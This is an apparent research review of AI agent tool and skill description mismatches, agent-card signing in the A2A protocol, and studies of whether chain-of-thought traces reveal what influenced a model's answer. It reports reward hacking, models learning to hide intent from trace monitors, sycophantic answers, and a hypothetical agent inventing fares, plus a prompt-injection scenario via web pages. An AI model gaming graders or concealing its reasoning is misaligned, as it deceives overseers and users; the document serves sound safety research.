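SkillScope flagged 487 skills, and the reviewers agreed on 413, a precision of 84.8%. It missed 15 that the reviewers flagged, a recall of 96.5%. People reviewed every skill, so these rates don't need the kind of correction that DCIChecker's recall needs. Nearly half of the false alarms concerned details of an ability that the description already covered. On a sample of 300 skills, removing the list of categories cut SkillScope's precision from 87.8% to 72.3%, because GPT-5 then misclassified more harmless details as violations.

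Of the 413 confirmed cases that SkillScope caught, 357 involved undeclared flows of data or undeclared execution:

- 212 skills used a credential, such as a key for an online service, and sent it to an outside service.
- 91 passed the user's input or local content to a program or a system command.
- 54 ran local programs, changed permissions or added software that the skill depends on.

The largest group may sound worse than it is, because sending a key to the service that issued it is a normal way to log in. The group includes both skills that openly use an outside service but don't mention the key and skills that present themselves as purely local. He and colleagues did not judge intent or look for actual damage. They also assumed that skill developers were not trying to evade the check, so the 9.4% is a poor guide to how many skills contain deliberately disguised code.

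The 9.4% for skills and the 9.93% for MCP tools mostly measure different things, so their similarity does little to confirm either figure. He and colleagues did not count overclaimed functions, which were the most common mismatch in the MCP survey.

### When a mismatch makes an agent fail

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, audited 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from a benchmark, before testing what happens when an agent uses a faulty one. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand, and about two-thirds of the skills had at least one. The rate is this high because they also counted contradictions between two passages of documentation, and between a skill and the environment it needs. One skill's documentation, for example, names version 6 of a graphics library in one place and version 7 in another. Only 37% of the inconsistencies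 were between documentation and code.

The experiment used 49 inconsistencies chosen from the GitHub skills, with a task built around each. The most direct way of doing the task ran into the flaw, and working around it took more effort. Each skill also had a repaired version, edited as little as possible. Three models attempted every task three times with the flawed skill and three times with the repaired one, which gave 441 pairs of runs. The models also attempted the tasks with no skill. A program that used no language model scored each result by the share of checks it passed.

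A run "followed the flaw into failure" if it failed a check tied to the flaw and the matching run with the repaired skill passed. A run "recovered" if it encountered the flaw but still passed the check.

| Model | Score with no skill | Score with flawed skill | Score with repaired skill | Followed the flaw into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
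| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

In the remaining runs, the agent failed with both versions, did not use the faulty part, or used it without any effect on the result.

All three models did better on average with a flawed skill than with none, so rejecting every inconsistent skill would have lowered their scores on these tasks. The models read the flawed skill in 97% of runs overall, and differed mainly in what they did afterwards. Overclaimed functions caused 41 of the 97 failures. Agents did better when the documentation directly contradicted the code, recovering in 13 of 18 such runs.

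Repairs did not always help. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the repaired skill raised the score on 30 of the 49 tasks and lowered it on 9. Fan and colleagues suggest that removing one inconsistency can lead an agent to take a different path that also fails.

The failure rates are not estimates for everyday use, where fewer tasks would lead an agent directly to the flaw. All three models are lighter than the best available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest without a skill and recovered most often, so a stronger model might recover even more often.

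The experiment has a larger limitation for anyone worried about undisclosed behaviour, which is that Fan and colleagues checked only the finished work. If the invented travel agent used a tool that found the cheapest fare but also uploaded the customer's passport details to an undeclared service, the result would pass because the task had succeeded. Fan and colleagues also left out nearly all cases in which code did more than its documentation described, because they considered these typically benign. The 212 skills that He and colleagues found with undeclared uses of credentials are a reason to doubt that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable model can often cope when a tool doesn't do what its documentation describes, but it has little bearing on hidden flows of data.

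### Which labels a client may trust

The Model Context Protocol specification requires client programs to distrust annotations, such as the read-only flag, unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that, in practice, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. These clients will rely on the flags of every server the user has installed, so the requirement does not protect against an honest developer's outdated label.

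The rule about annotations also does not solve the problem of descriptions. A client can ignore an annotation and ask the user to confirm every action, but a model that ignored descriptions would have little basis for choosing a tool.

In March 2026, the project had five open proposals for new annotations or related features and published questions for judging them. One question is whether a label is useful even when it comes from an untrusted server. A display title is, because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. Skipping a confirmation because of a read-only flag makes sense only if the flag is true, so that flag is not useful from an unknown server.

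Some of the proposals respond to a risk that remains even when every description is accurate, because it comes from combining tools and no single tool's description covers it. A tool that searches a customer's email may be safe on its own, but it becomes more dangerous when the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, because instructions hidden in a page could lead the model to send private mail to a stranger.

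### Agent cards and signatures

Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. An agent publishes its card at a standard location on its website. Other agents read the card to decide whether the agent suits a task and to learn how to contact it, according to the A2A Protocol project's discovery guide.

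Outsiders could not easily repeat the MCP survey on A2A agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents work together without access to one another's internals. This protects trade secrets and lets companies connect agents built in different ways, but it leaves a client with no code to compare with the card.

A publisher can sign its card. It first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and the spacing removed, so that copies with the same content are identical character for character. It then uses a private key to compute a signature from that text. A client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill, an address or a login requirement since the publisher signed. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the official software kits for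 A2A include functions for signing and checking cards.

Signing a card and verifying its signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for a framework that developers use to build agents, describes them as separate settings that the developer must turn on. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post from the software company API7, the specification allows publishers to sign cards and recommends that clients verify any signature they find. The client also needs a policy on whose keys it accepts, where it gets them and what it does when a publisher withdraws one. Without such a policy, a valid signature shows only that somebody with a key signed the card.

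With a good policy, a signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent has the listed skills. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 1.0.0 of the specification and confirms 11 security gaps that remain even when every party obeys every rule and turns on every optional protection. One gap is that a skill's entry, including its name, description and tags, consists entirely of the publisher's own statements. A travel company could list "visa applications" as a skill of an agent that cannot handle them, and sign the card. Other agents might then send it passport details and receive invented results, and the protocol would not register an error.

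Another gap is that A2A has each agent authenticate only the agent that contacted it directly. If a customer's assistant hires the travel agent, which then hires a visa agent, the visa agent can verify the travel agent but has no way within the protocol to verify the customer. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original customer and each handover, which would be passed along with the task.

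Other identity schemes aim at privacy. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire in September 2026, proposes signed cards from which an agent can reveal selected parts. According to the draft, existing cards expose every capability to anyone who looks and make an agent easy to track. With the proposed cards, the travel agent could show customers its booking skill and hide its internal accounting tools. A signature on the revealed part would not show whether the agent really had the skill.

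Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party endorse individual skills by signing a statement that ties each skill to a particular agent and its key for a limited period. Clients would have to obtain the endorser's key independently, because a dishonest publisher could put a false endorsement and a matching key in the same card. They tested the idea in a formal model of the protocol. The model produced a counterexample with A2A's existing protections but not after endorsements were added. They acknowledge that an endorsement would not cover how the agent behaves at run time. Its value would also depend on what the endorser had done before signing, such as testing the agent on visa applications whose correct outcomes the endorser already knew.

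## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what moved the answer

A reasoning trace is harder to check than a tool's description because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the written reasoning. Researchers instead change one thing in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the trace mentions what they changed.

Suppose the invented travel agent's instructions include a line about a commission that one airline pays the company. The agent books that airline, but it books a cheaper one when the line is removed. If the trace covers only departure times and fares, it omits what changed the choice. Most experiments use exam questions instead of flights, because a switch from answer C to answer B is easy to count. The added item is usually a *hint* that points to a particular answer.

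In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) left the prompt alone and edited the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

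In 2025 Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint on average in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

### Twelve models and six hints

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Open weights matter here because outsiders can run the test only on models that expose their full traces. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer.

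Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer switched to the hinted one. The five text hints influenced the model in 10,276 runs, about a third of the time. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, switched 186 answers. Young left it out of the main scoring because it adds no text that a trace could mention.

Young scored the 10,276 traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then voted on the traces with no match.

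| Hint | What the prompt adds | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
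| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the Sonnet judge, the traces acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed an answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

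Some of the switches may have been accidents, since any change to a prompt can change a model's reasoning. The sixth hint, which reordered the options, gives a rough estimate of how many. It switched about 3% of answers to the chosen wrong one, and some of those switches were probably due to the new position. The consistency hint switched about 11%, so accidents could account for perhaps a quarter of its cases. That would make the 35.5% somewhat too low, though accidents are a much smaller share of the cases for the stronger hints.

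### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The two scoring methods disagree most about the professor. In 883 traces, the two-stage method found an acknowledgement and the Sonnet judge did not. The reverse happened only twice. For example, a trace might note that a professor favours B and then give a chemistry argument that concludes B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the professor's view may not.

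Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that the choice of classifier affects the ranking of models as well as the overall faithfulness rate. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the two-stage method, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. The overall rate is 82.6% with the two-stage method, 74.4% with phrase searching alone, and 69.7% with the judge. No one labelled the traces by hand, so the study cannot show which method is most accurate. Young concludes that researchers should not compare rates from studies that used different classifiers.

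DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the method. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement all contributed to the higher scores. The figures therefore do not show that DeepSeek-R1 had become more open about its reasons.

The right standard depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention of the leaked answer key in the trace is enough to alert someone that the key reached the model. To explain why the model chose B, the trace must show that the choice depended on the key, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

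Which text the reader sees also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and final answers separately for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 runs where the model had followed it. The keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of runs, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its final answer, although 93% of its traces did. The keywords included everyday words such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint. Even so, a customer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements, and one who sees a summary of the trace would find only those included in the summary.

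### Incomplete traces and misleading ones

A trace that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over billions of parameters, so any short written account must leave things out.

They first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, at least 80% of the traces written after a hint had switched the answer did not mention it. They then put those traces through two other tests:

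- Replacing the trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing to it. In many settings this happened for more than 20% of the traces, and in one for 60%.
- Training the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. If forgetting any step changes the answer that the model gives without a trace, the test counts the trace as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces passed.

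The two tests also gave conflicting results. Gemma-3-4b did relatively well on the test that replaced the trace with dots and badly on the one in which the model forgot steps. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) calls all such measures proxies, because no gold standard exists when the model's true reasoning is unknown.

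Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the figure for Gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 90% at 16 traces. They take this as a sign that single traces are often incomplete. But the figure has to rise with more traces whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. Someone monitoring an agent usually has one trace per action, so the relevant figure is the chance that a single trace mentions the hint. With the other two hints, extra traces made little difference on the small models.

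Their strongest evidence comes from swapping traces between prompts. They took a trace that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and gave it to the same model with the original question but no hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer. The hint had therefore worked partly through the written reasoning, which was more than a justification added afterwards.

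This result is evidence that the trace is part of the computation, but it is less reassuring to a reader. If a commission influenced the travel agent's booking through ordinary remarks in the trace about departure times, those remarks would have helped produce the booking, but a customer reading them would not learn about the commission.

Only 36% of the mentions that the study's own judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

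*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose position Zaman and Srivastava dispute, recommends against treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but it also recommends continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, and mainly concerns how much a failed hint test counts against the rest of the trace.

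### When the model needs to write

A trace can be useful to a monitor even if it is not a faithful account. *Monitorability* is how well a separate reader, human or automatic, can predict a given property of a model's behaviour, here from its trace. If the travel agent writes "I will book without asking", a monitor can stop the booking even if the trace gives a false reason for it.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, prefer this standard because nobody can measure faithfulness directly. They also restate an argument that Emmons made with other colleagues earlier that year. On an easy task, a model can settle on its answer before it writes anything, so the trace may be a justification written afterwards. On a hard enough task, the model must write out intermediate steps to reach the answer. Those steps are part of the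 computation, and a monitor can read them. By this argument, a dangerous action that requires a lot of reasoning should leave incriminating text.

The argument would explain the poor results of many hint tests. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any reasoning, and the summary of the 2025 study limits its warning to tasks that do not require a trace. Some older results also fit the argument. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, writing a trace raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, and cutting the trace mattered most on those problems. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without a trace, and the trace hardly mattered. The results on a set of logic questions fit less well, because the trace often changed the answers but barely improved the score.

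*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a related problem with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models write less faithful traces on most tasks. A larger model may know more answers without working them out, so cutting its trace changes its answers less. The test may therefore partly measure how much a model knows.

Emmons and colleagues tested the readability of traces on hard problems in mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. They kept only the problems that each model had solved, and a language model graded each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales:

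- *Legibility*, meaning whether a person could follow the text.
- *Coverage*, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer.

All five models scored above 95% of the maximum on both scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest scores, 97.3% and 95.3%.

These scores are good evidence that the models wrote out readable reasoning when they solved hard problems, but they do not show that the traces mention everything that influenced the answer. A trace can contain a complete argument for a diagnosis and still omit a detail that made the model favour it. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of models' default behaviour and call for separate tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

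### Four levels of necessity

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the necessity argument directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They point out that a model may need a trace to solve a task without needing it for what the monitor is looking for, so they replace the division into necessary and unnecessary traces with four levels.

In their example, a model diagnoses patients and a monitor tries to detect whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. A *forward pass* is the computation that produces one token.

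| Level | What requires the trace | How this could happen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy, and the model could give the diagnosis immediately |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units first, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Reaching the answer and handling age | Age slightly biases the reasoning along the way, and the model cannot add its effect separately at the end |
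| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row that deal mainly with age | The model has to reason at length about what the patient's age implies |

Each level also meets the conditions of the levels above it in the table. Only Level 0 is consistent with the model having its answer first and writing the justification afterwards.

The levels also apply to misconduct. The travel agent may need a trace to compare fares, but it can slightly favour a partner airline without writing anything about the favouritism. If it planned to invent two competing fares, record them in the log and keep the customer from checking them, it would probably need to write many steps about the deception itself.

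### How often a trace should mention an influence

A model that gives the right diagnosis when the prompt includes the patient's age might have given it anyway, so a fair test cannot require every trace to mention age as a reason. Bürger and colleagues calculate the smallest share of traces that should mention it.

Let p11 be the probability that the model gives a chosen target answer, such as the correct diagnosis, when it writes a trace and the prompt includes the attribute. Let p01 be the same probability when the prompt omits the attribute. The second digit records that the model writes a trace in both cases. They assume that, with the attribute present, the model reaches the target answer without its help at most as often as it does when the attribute is absent. At least p11 − p01 of all runs must then owe the answer to the attribute. As a share of the runs that gave the target answer,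 this is

R = (p11 − p01) / p11.

The *articulation rate* is the share of those same runs in which the trace presents the attribute as an influence. The monitorability score is

score = min(1, articulation rate / R).

In an invented case, p11 = 0.50 and p01 = 0.40. In 1,000 runs with the attribute, the model gives the correct diagnosis 500 times. Without the attribute, it would have done so about 400 times. The attribute therefore influenced at least 100 of the 500 correct answers, and R = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. If only 5 of the 500 traces present the attribute as an influence, the articulation rate is 0.01 and the score is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, which means the traces reveal the influence at one-twentieth of the minimum rate at which it occurred.

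R is a lower bound on how often the model relies on a piece of evidence, so the score can be too high. Bürger and colleagues imagine a laboratory value that the model relies on whenever it is present. When the value is removed, the model still reaches the diagnosis half the time from other evidence. R is then 0.5, although the true share is 1, and a model that mentioned the value in half of its traces would get a perfect score.

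They calculate a score only if the attribute raises the probability of the target answer by more than 0.08. An attribute with an effect of 0.01 may have changed the answer in only a few close cases, and they do not think a trace must mention every such factor. For Level 1, they also require the probability of the target answer to be below 0.01 when the model writes no trace. This rules out cases where the model already had the answer before it started to write.

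### The patient's sex

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three difficult tasks. In each task, the model read a description of a patient or athlete and chose among 10 thyroid conditions, 48 other diseases or 14 Olympic sports. Bürger and colleagues removed one attribute at a time from the description.

For each attribute that looked promising in a first round, the researchers sampled 2,000 traces with it and 2,000 without it. They used half of the traces to decide whether the effect was large enough to count and the other half to calculate the score. Using the same traces for both would have favoured attributes whose effect looked large by chance, which would have inflated R and made the scores too low.

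Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled each attribute in each trace as not mentioned, mentioned or influential. Only the "influential" label counted, because models often repeat a patient's whole description before they start to reason. The researchers labelled 30 traces by hand, and DeepSeek agreed with 93% to 95% of their 498 labels.

On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a clinical field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either attribute as an influence, and both scores were close to zero even at Level 1. The 19% and 24% figures are averages over only the patients for whom the attribute had a large enough effect, so they do not describe every correct diagnosis in the data.

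On the task with 48 diseases, the scores for the patient's sex and age were also well below 1. The scores for a question about anaemia in the family and for the city that hosted the Olympics were below 1 too, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

A defender of the necessity argument could reply that these failures are only at Level 1. The model might do its difficult reasoning in the trace and then adjust the result for the patient's sex at the last moment, when it no longer needs to write. Bürger and colleagues tested this for the two thyroid attributes:

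1. They took a trace that the model had written without the attribute.
2. They interrupted it at 20 points and made the model answer immediately, to find the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed.
3. At that point, they added the attribute to the prompt but kept the trace, and the model's stored internal state for it, exactly as they were.
4. They recalculated only the answer.

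If the model could apply the attribute at the last moment, this should have changed the answer about as much as including the attribute from the start. The effect was only about 7% as large for the patient's sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore went through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above. Zaman and Srivastava reached a similar conclusion by swapping traces, with different models and an easier kind of task.

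Bürger and colleagues do not know why the traces omit the attributes. An attribute may bias many steps slightly. The model may also use it without comment, for example by applying the normal laboratory range for women. Or it may reason about the attribute internally and not write that down.

In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This suggests another explanation for the thyroid result. The patient's sex helped the model reach the correct diagnosis, so the model may have had no reason to mention it. If so, the thyroid result would be a poor guide to how often traces omit something improper. But a monitor that checks loan or hiring decisions for bias has to detect the same kind of influence, which seems useful and goes unmentioned.

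### How far the result extends

The experiments refute the claim that a trace becomes monitorable as soon as the model needs it to reach the answer, but not the earlier finding by Emmons and others that models struggled to hide reasoning they had to write down. Bürger and colleagues think the earlier experiments very probably reached Level 3.m. They expect traces to become monitorable at that level if m is large enough, though they have not tested this. They also note that a model could in principle write text unrelated to its reasoning during those m forward passes.

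They acknowledge several other limits:

- The models were small. The largest had 31 billion parameters, because the experiments needed about 5,000 hours on graphics processors even at that size.
- The tasks were benign. Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is no misconduct, and nobody has measured which level typical misconduct reaches.
- The score has no penalty for false alarms. A model that listed every attribute as influential would score perfectly.
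- What counts as a key influence is vague. The score rests on the assumption that an attribute with a clear overall effect is one that a trace ought to mention.
- The results describe sets of traces. If 100 of 500 correct answers owe something to the patient's sex, the experiment cannot identify which 100.

The last limit also affects the simpler hint tests, which count a single switched answer as proof that the hint influenced the model. Fixing the random seed does not help, because changing the prompt alters the token probabilities and can lead to different reasoning even if the hint is irrelevant.

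Developers have begun to publish measurements of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses public tests by Guan and colleagues, who introduced the score that Bürger and colleagues adapted. Its measure also penalises false alarms. The report samples 30 responses with each change to the prompt and 30 without. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, the estimated effect on a single question can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 1,000 responses. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but results for individual questions are weak evidence when based on samples of 30.

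### Clean traces and incriminating traces

The more often traces mention an influence that swayed the answer, the more a reader can infer from a trace that doesn't mention it. Suppose a commission sways 100 of the travel agent's 1,000 bookings, and the trace never mentions the commission in the other 900. If the trace mentions it in 70 of the 100 swayed bookings, about the average rate in Young's hint tests, 930 traces don't mention it, and 30 of those bookings were swayed. The absence of a mention then lowers the risk that a booking was swayed from 10% to 3.2%. If the trace mentions the commission in only 1 of the 100, as with the thyroid attributes, 999 traces don't mention it and 99 of those bookings were swayed, so the risk falls only to 9.9%.

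A clean trace is therefore better evidence against a long, difficult scheme than against a slight preference. The kind of task matters too. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained small models to use hints and then had other models try to detect the hint use. Reading the trace helped more with arithmetic problems than with common-sense questions. If the written calculation leads to 40 and the answer is 60, something other than the calculation supplied the answer. Many different arguments can support the answer to a common-sense question, so the trace may fit the answer even when the model used a hint. For the travel agent, a price comparison in the trace is easier to check against the booking than a remark that one airline is "more convenient".

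A reader can usually learn more from an incriminating trace than from an innocent-looking one. If the agent writes "the partner airline pays us more, so I will book it", the commission is now part of the text that the model uses in its later steps. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier research in which monitors reading the traces reliably caught models that cheated on programming tasks, but had mixed results with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These findings hold only for models trained in similar ways, because training can change what a model writes in its trace.

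The sentence about the commission is still a declaration. The airline's records can show whether the agent made the booking, but the sentence does not prove that it did, or that the commission decided the choice. In the 883 disputed traces about the professor, the model mentioned the hint, but the judge saw no dependence on it. The sentence does give an investigator something specific to test, so the company can run the same request several hundred times with the commission line in the prompt and several hundred times without it, and compare how often the agent books the partner airline. A clear difference would establish that the commission influences the agent's bookings, whatever the traces contain. It would not settle whether the commission decided the booking the customer complained about.

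## How training changes what a model writes in its reasoning

Training determines how often a model mentions an influence in its reasoning trace, and more training can raise or lower that rate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that monitorability may be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. The clearest danger comes from training that penalises the content of a trace.

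### Penalising the sentence without stopping the act

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. The reasoning trace is part of that text, so training changes it even if the grader scores only the final answer. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

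Suppose the travel company trains its agent with a grader that gives 1 point if the log contains a fare below some target. An honest search finds one 60% of the time. The agent can also write an invented fare into the log, which satisfies the grader 95% of the time. The company then adds a second grader that deducts half a point if the trace mentions an invented fare.

| What the agent does | Average score before the deduction | Average score after it |
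|---|---|---|
| Searches honestly | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Invents a fare and mentions it in the trace | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Invents a fare and does not mention it | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the deduction, honest searching scores higher than open cheating, but silent cheating still scores higher than both. What replaces open cheating depends on what the agent happens to try. If it always writes about the invented fare first, training pushes it towards honest searches. If it leaves this out even occasionally, those attempts get the best scores and become more common.

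Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, found that coding agents became more capable and better behaved after a little training against a monitor that read their reasoning traces. With enough of this training, however, the agents learned to hide their intent. That result led the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, to argue that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, later built a similar coding task for a much smaller model. The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating, with traces that fooled the monitor.

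### The Gemini 4 training run

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write there. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

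| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61%, relative to the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26%, relative to the start |
| Hacks that the model did not mention, as a share of all its hacks | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% does not seem to be the fall in the number of openly discussed hacks, because that would mean total hacking fell by nearly half, and the solutions showed more signs of hacking at the end of the run. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, of which 11.2 were silent and 88.8 open. A 61% fall would leave 34.6 open hacks. Since open hacks were 63.6% of the final total, that total would be about 54. If the total instead rose by 26%, to 126, about 46 hacks would be silent and 80 open, and open hacks would have fallen by only 10%.

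The two readings cannot both be right, and they probably conflict because the 61% figure is based on word counts. A model that now discusses a hack in two sentences of its trace instead of five is still discussing it openly.

Neither total is a measured count, but silent hacks increase in both cases, from 11 to about 20 in one and about 46 in the other. They would have decreased only if the total had fallen by more than 69%, and the rise in hack-like solutions is good evidence against that. So the penalty made the traces look much cleaner, while the model probably hacked at least as often as before.

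Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the main evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but it includes only one pair of runs.

### Rewarding traces that help a reader predict

If a penalty can make traces less informative, a suitable reward might make them more informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a trace when it helps a second model, the *simulator*, predict how the first model would answer a changed question. In the main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question omits it. The simulator reads the original question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. A model that always said the cue had influenced it would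 lose reward whenever removing the cue left its answer unchanged, because the simulator would have predicted a different answer.

If a trace misleads the simulator, the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. Before training, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on one set of logic problems. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The low false-alarm rate shows that the model had learned to mention a cue when it made a difference, rather than mentioning cues regardless of their effect. Instructions worked much less well than training.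 Even with a prompt that described the whole test, Qwen3-235B performed well below the trained version.

The cost was usually 1 to 2 points of accuracy. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would remove it.

The training lets a reader of the trace detect a model's flattery, but it does not make the model harder to sway. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that the answer is no. The trained model writes in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it will go along with the user's view. It then answers no.

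### Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

Anwar and colleagues use a reward that needs no list of possible influences. Its basis is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the trace and the output. For each attempt, before scaling, the reward is

log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log [average of P(output | prompt, trace) over a group of traces],

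where the group consists of 16 traces that the model wrote for the same prompt. Take a group of four for simplicity. If a booking has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the booking has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because it did not matter which trace the model had written.

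They tested the reward on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, in three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the coding task, a program could pass by memorising the two visible tests. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the language Lean, and an empty theorem passed the check.

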